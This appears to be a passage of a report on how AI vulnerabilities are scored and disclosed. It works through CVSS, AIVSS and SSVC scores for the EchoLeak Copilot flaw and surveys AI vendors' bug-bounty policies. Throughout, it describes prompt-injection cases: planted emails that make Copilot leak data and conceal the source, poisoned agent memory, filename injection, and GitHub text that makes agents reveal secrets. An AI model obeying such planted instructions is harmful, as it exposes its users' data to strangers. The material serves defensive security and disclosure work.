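CVSS belongs to FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. Under FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*, an assessor answers eight questions about a flaw. Each answer except the one about scope has a fixed weight. The table gives the answers and weights for EchoLeak, based on the vectors (coded lists of answers) in GCVE's copy of the record.

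| Metric | Question | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | From how far away can the attacker strike? | Network (0.85) | Network (0.85) |
| Attack complexity | Does success depend on conditions outside the attacker's control? | Low (0.77) | Low (0.77) |
| Privileges required | Does the attacker need an account? | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| User interaction | Must someone else take part? | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
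| Scope | Does the harm reach beyond the vulnerable component? | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | How much can the attacker read? | High (0.56) | High (0.56) |
| Integrity | How much can the attacker alter? | Low (0.22) | None (0) |
| Availability | How much can the attacker shut down? | None (0) | None (0) |

The first four answers measure how easy the attack is. Microsoft and the NVD agree on all four but disagree on scope and integrity.

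### The arithmetic behind 9.3 and 7.5

NIST, which runs the NVD, publishes the formulas in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*. The exploitability part multiplies the first four weights by a constant:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The impact part starts by combining the three kinds of harm:

1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

With the NVD's answers, this is 1 − 0.44 = 0.56. For an unchanged scope, the formula multiplies that figure by 6.42, which gives 3.60. The two parts add up to 7.48, and CVSS rounds up to the next tenth, so the score is 7.5.

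With Microsoft's answers, the combined harm is 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 = 0.6568. A changed scope has a steeper formula for impact:

7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)^15 = 4.72

It also multiplies the total by 1.08. The unrounded values of 3.89 and 4.72 add up to 8.60, and the multiplication gives 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3.

The NVD would have scored EchoLeak 8.6 if it had only marked the scope as changed, and 8.2 if it had only marked integrity as low. The disagreement over scope therefore accounts for more of the gap, though EchoLeak needs both changes to reach Critical.

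### Is Copilot one system with the mailbox?

The record contains no reasons for either vector, but both are defensible. Scope depends on whether the harm is limited to resources that a single authority controls. Copilot is a separate application that uses an employee's access to mail and files, and other Microsoft services control who may open those. The stolen data also left through the employee's browser. Microsoft's answer has a precedent in cross-site scripting, where assessors usually mark the scope as changed because the flaw is in a website and the harm occurs in a visitor's browser.

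Microsoft, however, sells the assistant and the mailbox as parts of one service, and Copilot was allowed to read everything it leaked. An assessor who sees them as one system with one set of permissions would leave the scope unchanged.

There is a smaller dispute over integrity. The attacker changed no stored documents, but the planted email determined part of what Copilot wrote and made Copilot hide its source. Whether that counts as altering data depends on whether the integrity of an assistant's answers needs protecting, which it probably does at a company that acts on them.

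Microsoft has not settled the question for its own products. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) shows a Copilot information disclosure flaw with the same base vector as EchoLeak and a score of 9.3. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) reproduces the record of a flaw in Copilot's Business Chat that scored 7.5. Its vector has unchanged scope and no loss of integrity, as in the NVD's score for EchoLeak. The two flaws may differ in ways that justify the different scores, but a customer cannot tell from the records.

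Two other choices could have changed the EchoLeak score by as much. Microsoft and the NVD both set user interaction to "none", although the victim had to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email. Marking it as required lowers Microsoft's score from 9.3 to 8.2 and the NVD's from 7.5 to 6.5, which is only Medium. Microsoft's published figure is also the base score, which leaves out the temporal metrics. In its full vector, these metrics record that nobody had shown working exploit code and that an official fix existed. They multiply the score by 0.91 and 0.95, which brings 9.3 down to 8.1.

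### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST released CVSS 4.0 in November 2023. It removed the scope metric, and the assessor now rates confidentiality, integrity and availability once for the vulnerable system and again for "subsequent systems", meaning any others the attack affects. Sophos' *Prioritizing Patching* lists the six resulting metrics. An assessor could now record separately that a planted email exposed Copilot's chat and that it exposed documents held elsewhere, where version 3.1 allowed one combined answer.

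User interaction can now be scored as "none", "passive" or "active". It is passive when the victim does something ordinary that happens to trigger the attack, such as opening a page or asking Copilot about a project, and active when the victim has to make a deliberate choice, such as dismissing a warning. This improves the scoring of attacks on assistants, because under version 3.1 an assessor had to either ignore the victim's ordinary question or treat it like a click on a malicious file.

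CVSS 4.0 also split attack complexity into two metrics. Attack complexity now covers the effort of getting past defences, while the new attack requirements metric covers conditions in the target that the attacker does not control.

CVSS version 4.0 replaced the short formula of earlier versions with a ranking. FIRST sorted the possible combinations of answers into 270 groups and had experts rank them, and the score is then adjusted within each group. GCVE's copy of the EchoLeak record, from November 2026, has no version 4.0 score, so the table gives four plausible ones. All four assume low attack complexity, no special attack requirements, an attacker who needs no account, a high loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity.

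| Reading of EchoLeak | No user interaction | Passive user interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot and the data it reads are one system | 8.7 | 7.1 |
| The data belongs to subsequent systems as well, which also lose confidentiality | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The new version shows the disagreement more clearly but does not resolve it. An assessor still has to decide where Copilot ends and the mailbox begins, and that decision changes the score by 0.5 or 1.2 points, depending on how the assessor scores the user's role.

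### An attack that works one time in a hundred

CVSS also has to deal with planted instructions that work only some of the time. Suppose one succeeds 1% of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 = 0.634

or about 63%. Ten attempts would give about 10%, and an attacker would need 299 to pass 95%. Measured attacks on agents fall short of this formula, but 100 emails to 100 employees is still a cheap campaign with a fair prospect of one leak.

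An assessor might record this in several places in CVSS, but none of them fits well. Under version 3.1, the obvious choice is high attack complexity, since FIRST reserves "low" for attacks that an attacker can expect to repeat successfully. That would cut EchoLeak's score from 9.3 to 7.5. But the metric has only two values, so a flaw that works half the time would get the same reduction as one that works once in a thousand tries. The reduction also assumes that unreliability deters attackers, but the sender loses almost nothing when an email fails.

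The attack requirements metric in CVSS 4.0 comes closer to covering attacks that succeed only some of the time. FIRST's description includes race conditions, where an attacker has to win on timing and may need to launch the attack several times. An attacker faces a similar problem when a model only sometimes follows a planted sentence. Marking the requirements as "present" would lower EchoLeak's score from 7.1 to 6.0 under the passive, single-system reading, but this metric also has no way to record how often an attack succeeds.

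Exploit maturity, the only threat metric in version 4.0, covers whether exploits exist and whether anyone is using them, but not how often they work. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) also describes supplemental metrics, one of which covers whether an attacker can automate the attack. Automation matters a great deal when the attack needs 100 tries, but supplemental metrics do not change the score.

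The success rate probably should not be in the base score. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* version 4.0 specification describes base metrics as characteristics that stay constant over time and across users' environments. A success rate changes whenever the vendor updates the model, and it depends on how hard the testers tried. A vendor could score the flaw as low complexity if the attack usually succeeds within a modest number of attempts, then publish the rate beside the score, with the number of attempts and the model version. Customers would see that the attack works and how persistent an attacker has to be.

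### Permissions that differ, and harm that comes later

The same assistant can be harmless at a company that lets it read a product catalogue and dangerous at one that connects it to payroll, but a CVSS base score has to describe both. FIRST says to assume the configuration in which the flaw is exploitable, which for a planted email means an assistant with access to something worth stealing. The resulting score is fair for the payroll company but overstates the risk for the other.

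Under version 3.1, FIRST's *User Guide* allows a vendor to publish several base scores for a flaw that affects multiple product versions, platforms or operating systems. Customers' choices of tools are a different kind of variation, and there may be thousands of combinations. For a flaw in a shared library, whose makers cannot track every program that uses it, the guide advises assessors to assume a reasonable worst case. Scoring a language model that many products share would require the same assumption, and the worst case for a model is close to the maximum score whenever somebody has given it powerful tools.

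An agent's later actions are even harder to score. FIRST asks assessors to limit the impact to a final outcome that they are confident an attacker can achieve. With SQL injection, that outcome is clear because the attacker reads the table. With an agent, it depends on what the model does afterwards. OWASP gives the example of an attacker who spends weeks planting small, seemingly harmless preferences in a marketing agent's long-term memory, until the agent publishes an article with malicious links. An assessor scoring the flaw on the day of the first message would see a stranger able to add a line to a memory store, which is a low loss of integrity, while an assessor scoring it on the day of publication would see a stranger able to publish under the company's name.

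The subsequent-system metrics can account for that second outcome if the assessor foresees it. Two assessors who foresee different outcomes will give different scores, and both can claim to have followed the instructions.

### How AIVSS adds the agent to the score

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) assumes that an agent's abilities multiply the harm of an ordinary flaw. OWASP gives the example of a SQL injection that scores 8.0 in a passive reporting tool, and argues that the same flaw is far worse in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current version to March 2026.

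The assessor begins with a CVSS version 4.0 score. OWASP rules out version 3.1 scores because the metrics differ, so neither of EchoLeak's published scores can go into the formula. The assessor then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors and adds them up. The result determines how much of the distance between the CVSS score and 10 the agent's abilities fill:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

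AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if neither does. The default is 0.97 because, according to OWASP, exploits written in plain language need no compiling and attackers can use AI to turn a description into a working attack. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for absent or weak defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, validated ones.

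The next table defines the ten factors and gives two hypothetical raters' scores for Copilot as it was when EchoLeak worked. Both raters follow OWASP's rubric, but one reads it leniently and the other strictly.

| Factor | What it measures | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acting without a person's approval | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tools | Breadth and power of the tools it can use | 0 | 0.5 |
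| Language | Reliance on natural language to control what it does | 0.5 | 1 |
| Context | Use of surrounding data to decide on actions | 0.5 | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Variation in behaviour for the same input | 0.5 | 1 |
| Opacity | Difficulty of tracing why it acted | 0.5 | 1 |
| Persistence | Memory that lasts between sessions | 0.5 | 1 |
| Identity | Ability to take on different roles or permissions | 0 | 0.5 |
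| Multi-agent | Coordination with other agents | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | Ability to change its own prompts, tools or code | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum** | | **2.5** | **6.5** |

The lenient rater notes that Copilot could only read data and answer questions. The strict rater replies that its answers made a browser contact an outside server without anyone's approval. On opacity, the lenient rater gives Copilot credit for keeping partial logs, while the strict rater points out that the victim would have seen only a broken image. They disagree on non-determinism because the rubric rewards guardrails and Copilot had several, but the attack got past all of them.

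Take the lowest version 4.0 reading, 7.1. Ravia's article is a detailed walkthrough, so the threat multiplier is 0.97, and every defence had failed, so the mitigation factor is 1. The lenient rater gets

7.1 + 2.9 × 0.25 × 0.97 = 7.8

and the strict rater gets

7.1 + 2.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 8.9

Both scores are High. If the raters treat the mailbox as a subsequent system and start from 8.3, they get 8.7, which is still High, and 9.4, which is Critical.

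### Whether the factors raise the score

In version 0.8, the ten factors can only raise a score or leave it unchanged, because the uplift is never negative. Lakera's *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS* describes the earlier formula as an average of the CVSS score and the agent score, adjusted for the current threat. Averaging lowers the result whenever the agent score is smaller than the CVSS score. For EchoLeak at 7.1, the lenient rater's 2.5 would have produced 4.8 and the strict rater's 6.5 would have produced 6.8, both Medium, before any adjustment for threat. The flaw would have scored lower in an agent than in a program without one, the reverse of what OWASP intended.

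The mitigation factor can still pull the final result below the CVSS score. Copilot had classifiers and link filters, which a rater could fairly call partial defences because OWASP's description of "partial" includes incomplete ones. The lenient rater's 7.8 would then become 6.5, below their CVSS score of 7.1. The factor for strong defences is 0.67, so a flaw behind them cannot score above 6.7 or be rated High, even if attackers are using it. OWASP calls this value provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report data.

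The uplift pushes scores towards the top of the scale. OWASP scores ten examples, one for each of its core risks for agents. Under CVSS, three are Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low, while under AIVSS seven are Critical and three High. This makes the AIVSS ratings less useful for deciding which findings to fix first.

AIVSS gives an agent a higher score for non-determinism if it behaves unpredictably. If everything else is equal, an agent that follows a planted instruction once in a hundred tries therefore scores higher than one that follows it every time, by about 0.3 at a CVSS score of 7.1. OWASP reasons, correctly, that unpredictable agents are harder to test and contain. But CVSS normally treats an unreliable exploit as less severe, so unreliability lowers one half of the combined score and raises the other.

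OWASP's scoring also double counts some risks. In its example of tool misuse, the CVSS score is already 9.4, partly because the agent is connected to internal development systems that the attacker could go on to infect. The assessor then gives the agent full marks for tools and for working with other agents, largely because of those same connections. The SQL injection example has the same problem if the assessor counts what the agent can reach, because CVSS 4.0's subsequent-system metrics can include the competitor's copy of the data.

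### Would two raters agree?

The two hypothetical raters differ on eight of the ten factors. OWASP's own examples suggest that real assessors would also differ, because the scores sometimes depart from the rubric. Under the rubric, an agent gets full marks for self-modification only if it can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code, but OWASP gives them to a public relations agent that only retrieves documents from a poisoned database. The rubric bases opacity on whether someone can trace why the agent acted. In an example about a deepfake used to extort a chief executive, OWASP gives full marks for opacity because the victim would not notice the deception. A water treatment agent gets full marks for working with other agents because it controls pumps.

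If the people who wrote the rubric stretch it in this way, a security team reading it for the first time will too. OWASP surveyed its contributors in December 2025 and found that their average rankings of the ten risks were close together, spanning at most 31% of the possible range. A scoring system needs a test in which two people score the same flaw, but the survey asked only which risks are worse. Contributors ranked goal and instruction manipulation, the category closest to prompt injection, near the top, but it has the lowest AIVSS score in the worked examples, 7.1, because OWASP chose a scenario in which the assistant only gives inaccurate answers.

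OWASP warns users about false precision, telling them to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent and to compare findings by severity band. This helps only when raters' scores fall in the same band, and the two readings of EchoLeak that start from a baseline of 8.3 fall in different bands.

AIVSS is more useful as a checklist than as a score. If the uplift is large compared with the CVSS score, OWASP advises reducing the agent's autonomy, tools or memory rather than focusing on patching the underlying flaw. David C gives nearly the same advice. Developers can use the factor list to see which permissions to look at. Spektion, a security vendor that reviewed the system in July 2026, objects that it is hard to adopt and that the scores are hard to keep current. The second objection is serious, because an administrator who connects one new tool to an agent changes the score of every flaw in it.

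### Letting the customer finish the score

CVSS already accounts for differences between customers through its environmental metrics, which let an organisation replace any base answer with one that fits its own installation and mark which kinds of harm matter most to it. A Copilot customer that used sensitivity labels to keep confidential files out of the assistant's reach could change the loss of confidentiality from high to low, which would lower Microsoft's score from 9.3 to 7.2.

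This handles an agent's permissions better than AIVSS does, because the customer changes the harm rating directly. But it is a lot of work for the customer, who has to know what the assistant can reach and repeat the exercise for each flaw and each new connection. FIRST sets the defaults in version 4.0 to the worst case, so an organisation that skips the exercise gets the highest score.

CISA uses Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which produces a decision instead of a number. An analyst answers a few multiple-choice questions about whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether attackers can automate the attack, whether it gives them partial or total control, and how much the affected system matters to the organisation's mission and to public well-being. A decision tree then puts the flaw in one of four categories (Track, Track*, Attend or Act). Track means fixing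 the flaw on the normal schedule, and Act means that the organisation's leaders should get involved at once.

CISA publishes answers to the first three questions and leaves the rest to each organisation. For EchoLeak, GCVE's copy of those answers lists no exploitation, an attack that can be automated, and total technical impact. A company that used Copilot for meeting notes could therefore choose a lower category than a ministry that had connected it to sensitive files, and both would have used the method correctly.

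SSVC's coarse questions do not remove the disagreement about EchoLeak. On 11 June 2025, CISA marked the technical impact as "partial", according to a copy of the record's change history, and the record now has "total". "Partial" fits an attacker who read what one employee could open, while "total" fits one who controlled what Copilot did. Microsoft and the NVD disagreed over scope in much the same way. The disagreement matters less in SSVC, because a flaw that nobody is exploiting usually stays in the lower categories either way. OWASP's AIVSS team is drafting its own SSVC decision tree for agents, to use alongside the score.

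FIRST's Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, separately from its severity. On 16 November 2026, GCVE listed a 7.2% chance for EchoLeak, higher than for 94% of other vulnerabilities. STAR Labs lists 0.5% for the Copilot flaw with the same base vector. EchoLeak's publicity may explain the difference, but the higher figure is of little use to Copilot's customers because Microsoft had repaired the service 18 months before GCVE's listing.

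### Microsoft's own scale

Microsoft also rates flaws on its own scale. In August 2023, it extended the scale with a severity classification for AI systems that has three new categories (Microsoft, 2023). Inference manipulation, which includes prompt injection, covers attacks that change a model's response to individual requests without changing the model. The second category covers tampering with the model itself, for instance through its training data, and the third covers attacks that infer private information about the training data or the model. Microsoft uses the classification as a guideline for sorting reports and also considers how easy the flaw is to exploit.

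Microsoft's approach is closer to Thacker's view that the harm matters more than the method. Microsoft rated both of the Copilot flaws that STAR Labs lists as Critical, although their CVSS scores were 9.3 and 7.5. Giving them the same rating makes more sense for a customer, since both flaws let a stranger with no account read confidential data over a network.

The scale is limited as a general replacement for CVSS because Microsoft wrote it and applies it to its own products. A company that also uses assistants from Google and Salesforce cannot use it to decide which assistant to deal with first.

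### The case for leaving CVSS as it is

Severity scores are useful because they allow comparison across all software. An administrator with 300 findings, four of them about agents, needs to compare those four with the other 296. OWASP states that AIVSS scores are not directly comparable with CVSS base scores, although both use the same severity bands and ten-point scale. Some people will sort both in one column anyway, and the agent flaws will rise to the top because the AIVSS formula, at its default setting, can raise their scores but not lower them.

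EchoLeak is also weak evidence that CVSS underrates these attacks, because Microsoft rated it Critical using the ordinary metrics. The problem was that the NVD scored two of those metrics differently, and adding ten metrics with vaguer answers would make such disagreements more frequent. Several of the flaws in coding agents were conventional mistakes in a harness, which CVSS was designed to score, and the Gemini CLI flaw that needed no prompt injection received the maximum score.

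CVSS can reflect harm from an agent's later actions, although supporters of AIVSS can argue that it scores such flaws too low. OWASP's example of gradual goal manipulation scores 2.1 under CVSS, which few administrators would treat as urgent. But OWASP assumed that the assistant had no relevant tools and that the damage was limited to inaccurate answers. If an attacker could use the same technique to make an agent send money, the assessor could record a high loss of integrity in a subsequent system, and the CVSS score would rise without AIVSS.

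FIRST already lets industries add to the standard CVSS metrics. SecurityWeek reported when CVSS 3.1 came out that its extensions framework lets a scoring provider add metrics while keeping the official ones, and named healthcare and the car industry among the likely users. An extension for agents could record the two facts that CVSS leaves out, the success rate at a stated number of attempts and the tools the agent needs for the attack to do harm. The official score would stay comparable, and customers without agents could ignore the extension.

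The easier fix would be for FIRST to publish worked examples, with agreed CVSS vectors for a planted email, a poisoned memory and a pipeline agent that a stranger can start. These could include a ruling on whether an assistant and the mailbox it reads are one system. That ruling alone would have removed more than half of the gap between the scores of 9.3 and 7.5.

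## What AI vendors accept as a vulnerability report

A vendor usually decides whether a reported flaw is a vulnerability before anyone gives it an identifier, a weakness type or a severity score. Many companies publish rules for such reports. A vulnerability disclosure policy tells outsiders what they may test and where to send their findings, and a bug bounty programme also offers payment.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, University of Edinburgh, 2025) collects the rules of 264 AI vendors as they stood in August 2025. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since changed theirs.

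### How the Edinburgh researchers collected and coded the policies

The three researchers chose their sample from the market research firm Gartner's product lists in nine categories, including model providers, code assistants and data science platforms. They left out companies that only put someone else's chatbot on their website. Their preliminary look at smaller vendors suggested that these companies had not yet adopted AI disclosure rules, so the wider market is probably less prepared than the results indicate.

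For each vendor, they searched the main bounty platforms, the web and security.txt files, in which websites list their security contacts. They found no reporting channel, not even an email address, for 96 vendors (36%). They may have missed some channels, but someone with a flaw to report would have had the same trouble finding them. About 40% of vendors offered bounties, 16% had a disclosure policy without payment, and 21 vendors gave only a contact address. Model providers did best, with 8% lacking a channel, compared with 68% of data science and machine learning platforms.

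The researchers then searched the 168 policies for AI terms taken from glossaries by NIST, OWASP and a security industry association. Only 48 vendors, or 18% of the sample, mentioned AI issues. The researchers divided those vendors' passages into 422 units and labelled each by theme. Two researchers independently labelled the same 100 units, and one researcher labelled the rest. The two reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement after correcting for chance. The researchers also compared archived versions of the policies and found 205 AI-related changes since 2018.

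### What the 71% for prompt injection measures

Piao and colleagues report that vendors' policies mentioned prompt injection 14 times and put it in scope 10 times (71%). The policies mentioned jailbreaking 11 times and put it in scope three times (27%). At most 10 of the 264 vendors, under 4%, therefore told researchers in writing that they accepted reports of prompt injection.

More vendors would probably accept a report of an AI flaw than mention such flaws in their policies. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, did not mention them in its policy but had patched one in which a prompt injection led its agent to run an attacker's code.

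Vendors were most willing to accept flaws described by their result. Policies listed unauthorised access to data nine times and always accepted it. Across all the categories defined by a security goal, such as data access, authentication and system integrity, the acceptance rate was 91%. A researcher who got a help-desk assistant to reveal another customer's records could report it as a data access flaw or a prompt injection, and the study suggests that vendors are more likely to accept the first. Thacker's advice to report what an attack achieves matches how vendors write their rules.

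Among vendors that excluded some AI issues, eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven cited expected model behaviour, five cited poor reproducibility and four cited low risk. Only two argued that they could not patch the problem, though one was OpenAI.

Of the 33 bounty programmes that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more than they did for most other flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than its highest reward for a conventional flaw.

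### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles.

| Profile | Vendors | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 (17%) | Explain how to report AI issues |
| Silent | 115 (44%) | Have a channel but do not address AI |
| Restrictive | 103 (39%) | Have no channel, or refuse AI reports |

In the proactive group, nine vendors, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, give definitions, examples or testing guides. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, mostly add AI products or attack names to an existing list. The other eight send AI issues to a separate form or address and pay nothing for them. OpenAI was one of these eight when the researchers collected their data.

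Of the 103 vendors in the restrictive profile, 96 have no channel for reporting any kind of flaw, so the profile reflects attitudes to AI less than its name suggests. The other seven refused AI reports outright. One of them, the Brazilian bank Nubank, described its exclusion of applications based on language models as temporary.

Some vendors don't say whether they count prompt injection as a vulnerability. Some of them host their reporting programmes on HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which have added OWASP's categories for language models to their submission forms. A researcher can therefore select "prompt injection" from a menu without knowing whether the vendor counts it as one.

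Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse AI reports add up to 53, but only 48 policies reportedly mention AI. The figure for accepted hallucination reports is 17% in one place and 14% in another. The abstract gives the number of academic articles as 260, and the methods section gives it as 359. These discrepancies don't change the overall findings, but the smaller percentages are approximate.

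### Policies against incidents and research

To check whether vendors' rules covered the problems that occur in practice, the researchers also linked 320 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from press reports, to vendors in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation 15%, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such content. The technical problems that policies cover accounted for about 29% of incidents.

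This is weak evidence that vendors are worrying about the wrong things. Journalists notice an offensive chatbot answer more easily than stolen email, and vendors may fix a security flaw without telling anyone, as Piao and colleagues acknowledge. Bounties also work poorly for misinformation, because it has no single fault for a finder to locate.

Policies followed research by several years in some areas. Academics published the first attack that copied a model through its public interface in 2016, and the first vendors to accept reports of such attacks, Google and Microsoft, did so in 2023. The researchers find a shorter delay for prompt injection because they date a special note on it in the rules of Asana, which makes work-management software, to 2020. That date is almost certainly wrong, since Willison introduced the term in September 2022 and the paper gives both March and June for Asana's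 change. Without that example, there is much less evidence of an early response to prompt injection.

### The rules at four large vendors

The study predates most of the rules now in force at the largest vendors. Google launched a dedicated AI programme in October 2025, which Particle News' *Google launches dedicated AI bug bounty with rewards up to $30,000* and Briefly's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* summarise. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in April 2026, contains the main rules for its consumer assistant. OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Bug Bounty in March, and Anthropic published its current policy on HackerOne in May.

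| | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection that counts | Leaks data or causes an unauthorised action | Affects a user other than the attacker | Hijacks a victim's agent to do harm or leak data | The policy does not mention injection |
| Reproducibility | No threshold in the summaries | Works on the latest patched version | At least 50% of the time | Detailed steps and a working demonstration |
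| Main exclusions | Jailbreaks, alignment issues, injections that only change content | System prompt leaks, content issues | Jailbreaks, content-policy bypasses without demonstrable harm | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations |
| Payment | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | $250 to $30,000 | No amounts in the announcement | $100, at its discretion, if the report only changes documentation |

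**Google.** The phrase in the Edinburgh paper's title comes from Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which distinguish a security vulnerability, where a loophole needs a fix, from an "abuse risk" that is often part of how a feature works. The newer programme extends that one and pays according to the harm. Google pays the most for reports of attacks that make a flagship product take a rogue action, up to $15,000 for theft of sensitive data, and up to $5,000 for phishing, model theft and manipulation of an assistant's context. According to OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, Google's examples include a planted prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. The January calendar invitation, which exposed private meetings, resembles the email example.

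Microsoft rates an injection that steals another user's data as Critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything and Important if the victim has to click. It pays at most $8,000 for "inference manipulation", which includes prompt injection, but up to $20,000 for command injection and server-side request forgery and up to $30,000 for code injection. If a report fits several categories, Microsoft pays the highest single award. Someone reporting a chain of flaws like EchoLeak therefore has a reason to emphasise the relay through Microsoft's own server, which a programmer can fix, over the model following the email's instructions.

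This standing programme covers Copilot for personal accounts. The workplace version, which EchoLeak affected, had its own programme from 17 February to 18 March 2026, open only to participants in a hacking event. That programme excluded flaws that Microsoft would address only by changing documentation, and agents that customers had built insecurely.

In the policy that Piao and colleagues read, OpenAI wrote that model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly" and did not suit a bounty. It now invites reports of third-party prompt injection, but through a separate programme for problems that may not "meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* notes that OpenAI's safety and security teams may pass reports between their programmes. OpenAI can therefore pay for a report of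 an injection without accepting that the injection is a vulnerability. For problems outside its listed categories, OpenAI considers a reward only if the finder shows a direct path to harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps", so it still takes into account whether such problems can be fixed.

**Anthropic.** The public programme covers infrastructure and code, and excludes model content and responses. Anthropic has paid for injections that exposed secrets, including Meged's, although the exclusion could be read to rule them out, since every injection works through a model's response. An unpaid programme, which closed on the day the current policy appeared, had excluded "adversarial testing of our models" (Anthropic, 2026). The current policy drops that wording but does not explain whether planted instructions are in scope. Jailbreaks fall under the separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty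 Program*, which seeks "universal" jailbreaks, general techniques that work across many prompts.

### Half the time

OpenAI's 50% threshold is the clearest reproducibility rule of the four and also the easiest to criticise. tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026) argues that such a rule excludes most real findings, such as an injection that succeeds 8% of the time, when it is applied to a system whose behaviour varies between runs. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who planted that text in nine emails would have a better than even chance of at least one success. The rule may also encourage finders to hold back a working attack while they look for wording that succeeds more often, which delays the report and produces a more dangerous attack.

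The case for the vendor's threshold is that somebody has to check each report and later check the fix. If an attack worked half the time, five failures in a row after a fix give about 95% confidence that its old success rate no longer holds. An attack that worked 8% of the time needs 36 failures for the same confidence. Across thousands of reports, many of them written by AI tools, those extra tests add a lot of work. The threshold also applies to one particular attack, whereas benchmark results average over many. An agent that resists 97% of attempts overall may still fail against a few texts nearly every time, and those attacks meet the threshold. The malicious email that OpenAI described would just qualify, since it succeeded in half of the company's own tests.

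A vendor could ask for the number of successes in a stated number of attempts and weigh that against the harm. An 8% success rate deserves attention if the attack loses a company's payroll records, but not if it produces a rude summary. Microsoft's rule that a flaw must be "reproducible" allows this, but a finder cannot tell in advance how many failures Microsoft will tolerate.

### Known limits and intended behaviour

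In January 2026, cybersecurity engineer John Russell published four findings about Microsoft Copilot that Microsoft had rejected. According to TecnetOne's *Copilot and Prompt Injection*, they included direct and indirect prompt injection that exposed the system prompt. HackingPassion also lists a way to bypass the limits on uploaded files and a way to run commands inside Copilot's sandbox. Microsoft closed the cases because the findings "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities". Russell disagreed, and the exchange started a wider argument about whether such behaviour is a flaw or a known limit of language models.

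Microsoft's published rules support its answer on the system prompt, since it does not consider extracting one to be a vulnerability. Running commands in a sandbox is also unremarkable if the sandbox exists to run them and they don't reach anyone else's data. In Russell's favor, the similar leak in OpsTree REMS has a CVE record, so whether such a leak counts as a vulnerability depends partly on who is judging. Indirect injection is also more troubling than direct injection, because planted text that can make Copilot reveal its prompt to one user might make it do something worse to another, though Microsoft leaves it to the finder to demonstrate that.

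Microsoft accepted another Copilot report in the same month. Varonis had found an attack it called Reprompt, in which a single link could take over a victim's session and extract data, and Microsoft patched the flaw, according to TechRepublic's *How 'Reprompt' Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). In August, Microsoft patched another flaw from Varonis that also started with a crafted link and could alter the assistant's memory, according to an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026). Across these cases, Microsoft's decision depended fairly consistently on whether the finder had shown harm to somebody else.

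Tenable and the vendor of GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, disagreed about whether a reported behaviour was intended. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes how text in a file name could act as an instruction to the assistant. The vendor replied that this was not a security issue because Workspace Trust, a feature that asks developers whether they trust a folder, should deal with it. On this view, a developer who trusts a folder has accepted whatever is in it. But developers answer the trust question once, usually with the code in mind, and the folder's contents can change afterwards, as Breen's attack on Claude Code showed. Eclipse Theia has a CVE record for a comparable fault involving file names.

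Tenable, a professional security firm, also took four weeks to find out where to report its finding, although GitHub is one of the better-organised vendors. It asked GitHub for a contact on 9 July 2025, and GitHub directed it to HackerOne, which Tenable could not use. On 6 August Tenable noticed that GitHub had made the assistant's code public, with instructions to report flaws to Microsoft, and submitted its finding there.

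Vendors sometimes pay for a finding that they still treat as a known limit. Security researcher Aonan Guan showed that text planted on GitHub could make agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub reveal secrets. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that GitHub first called his finding a "known issue" that it "could not reproduce", and later paid him $500. Anthropic asked whether the technique could also steal GitHub tokens. When Guan confirmed that it could, Anthropic raised the finding's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4, paid $100 and added to the security section of its documentation. Google paid an undisclosed amount.

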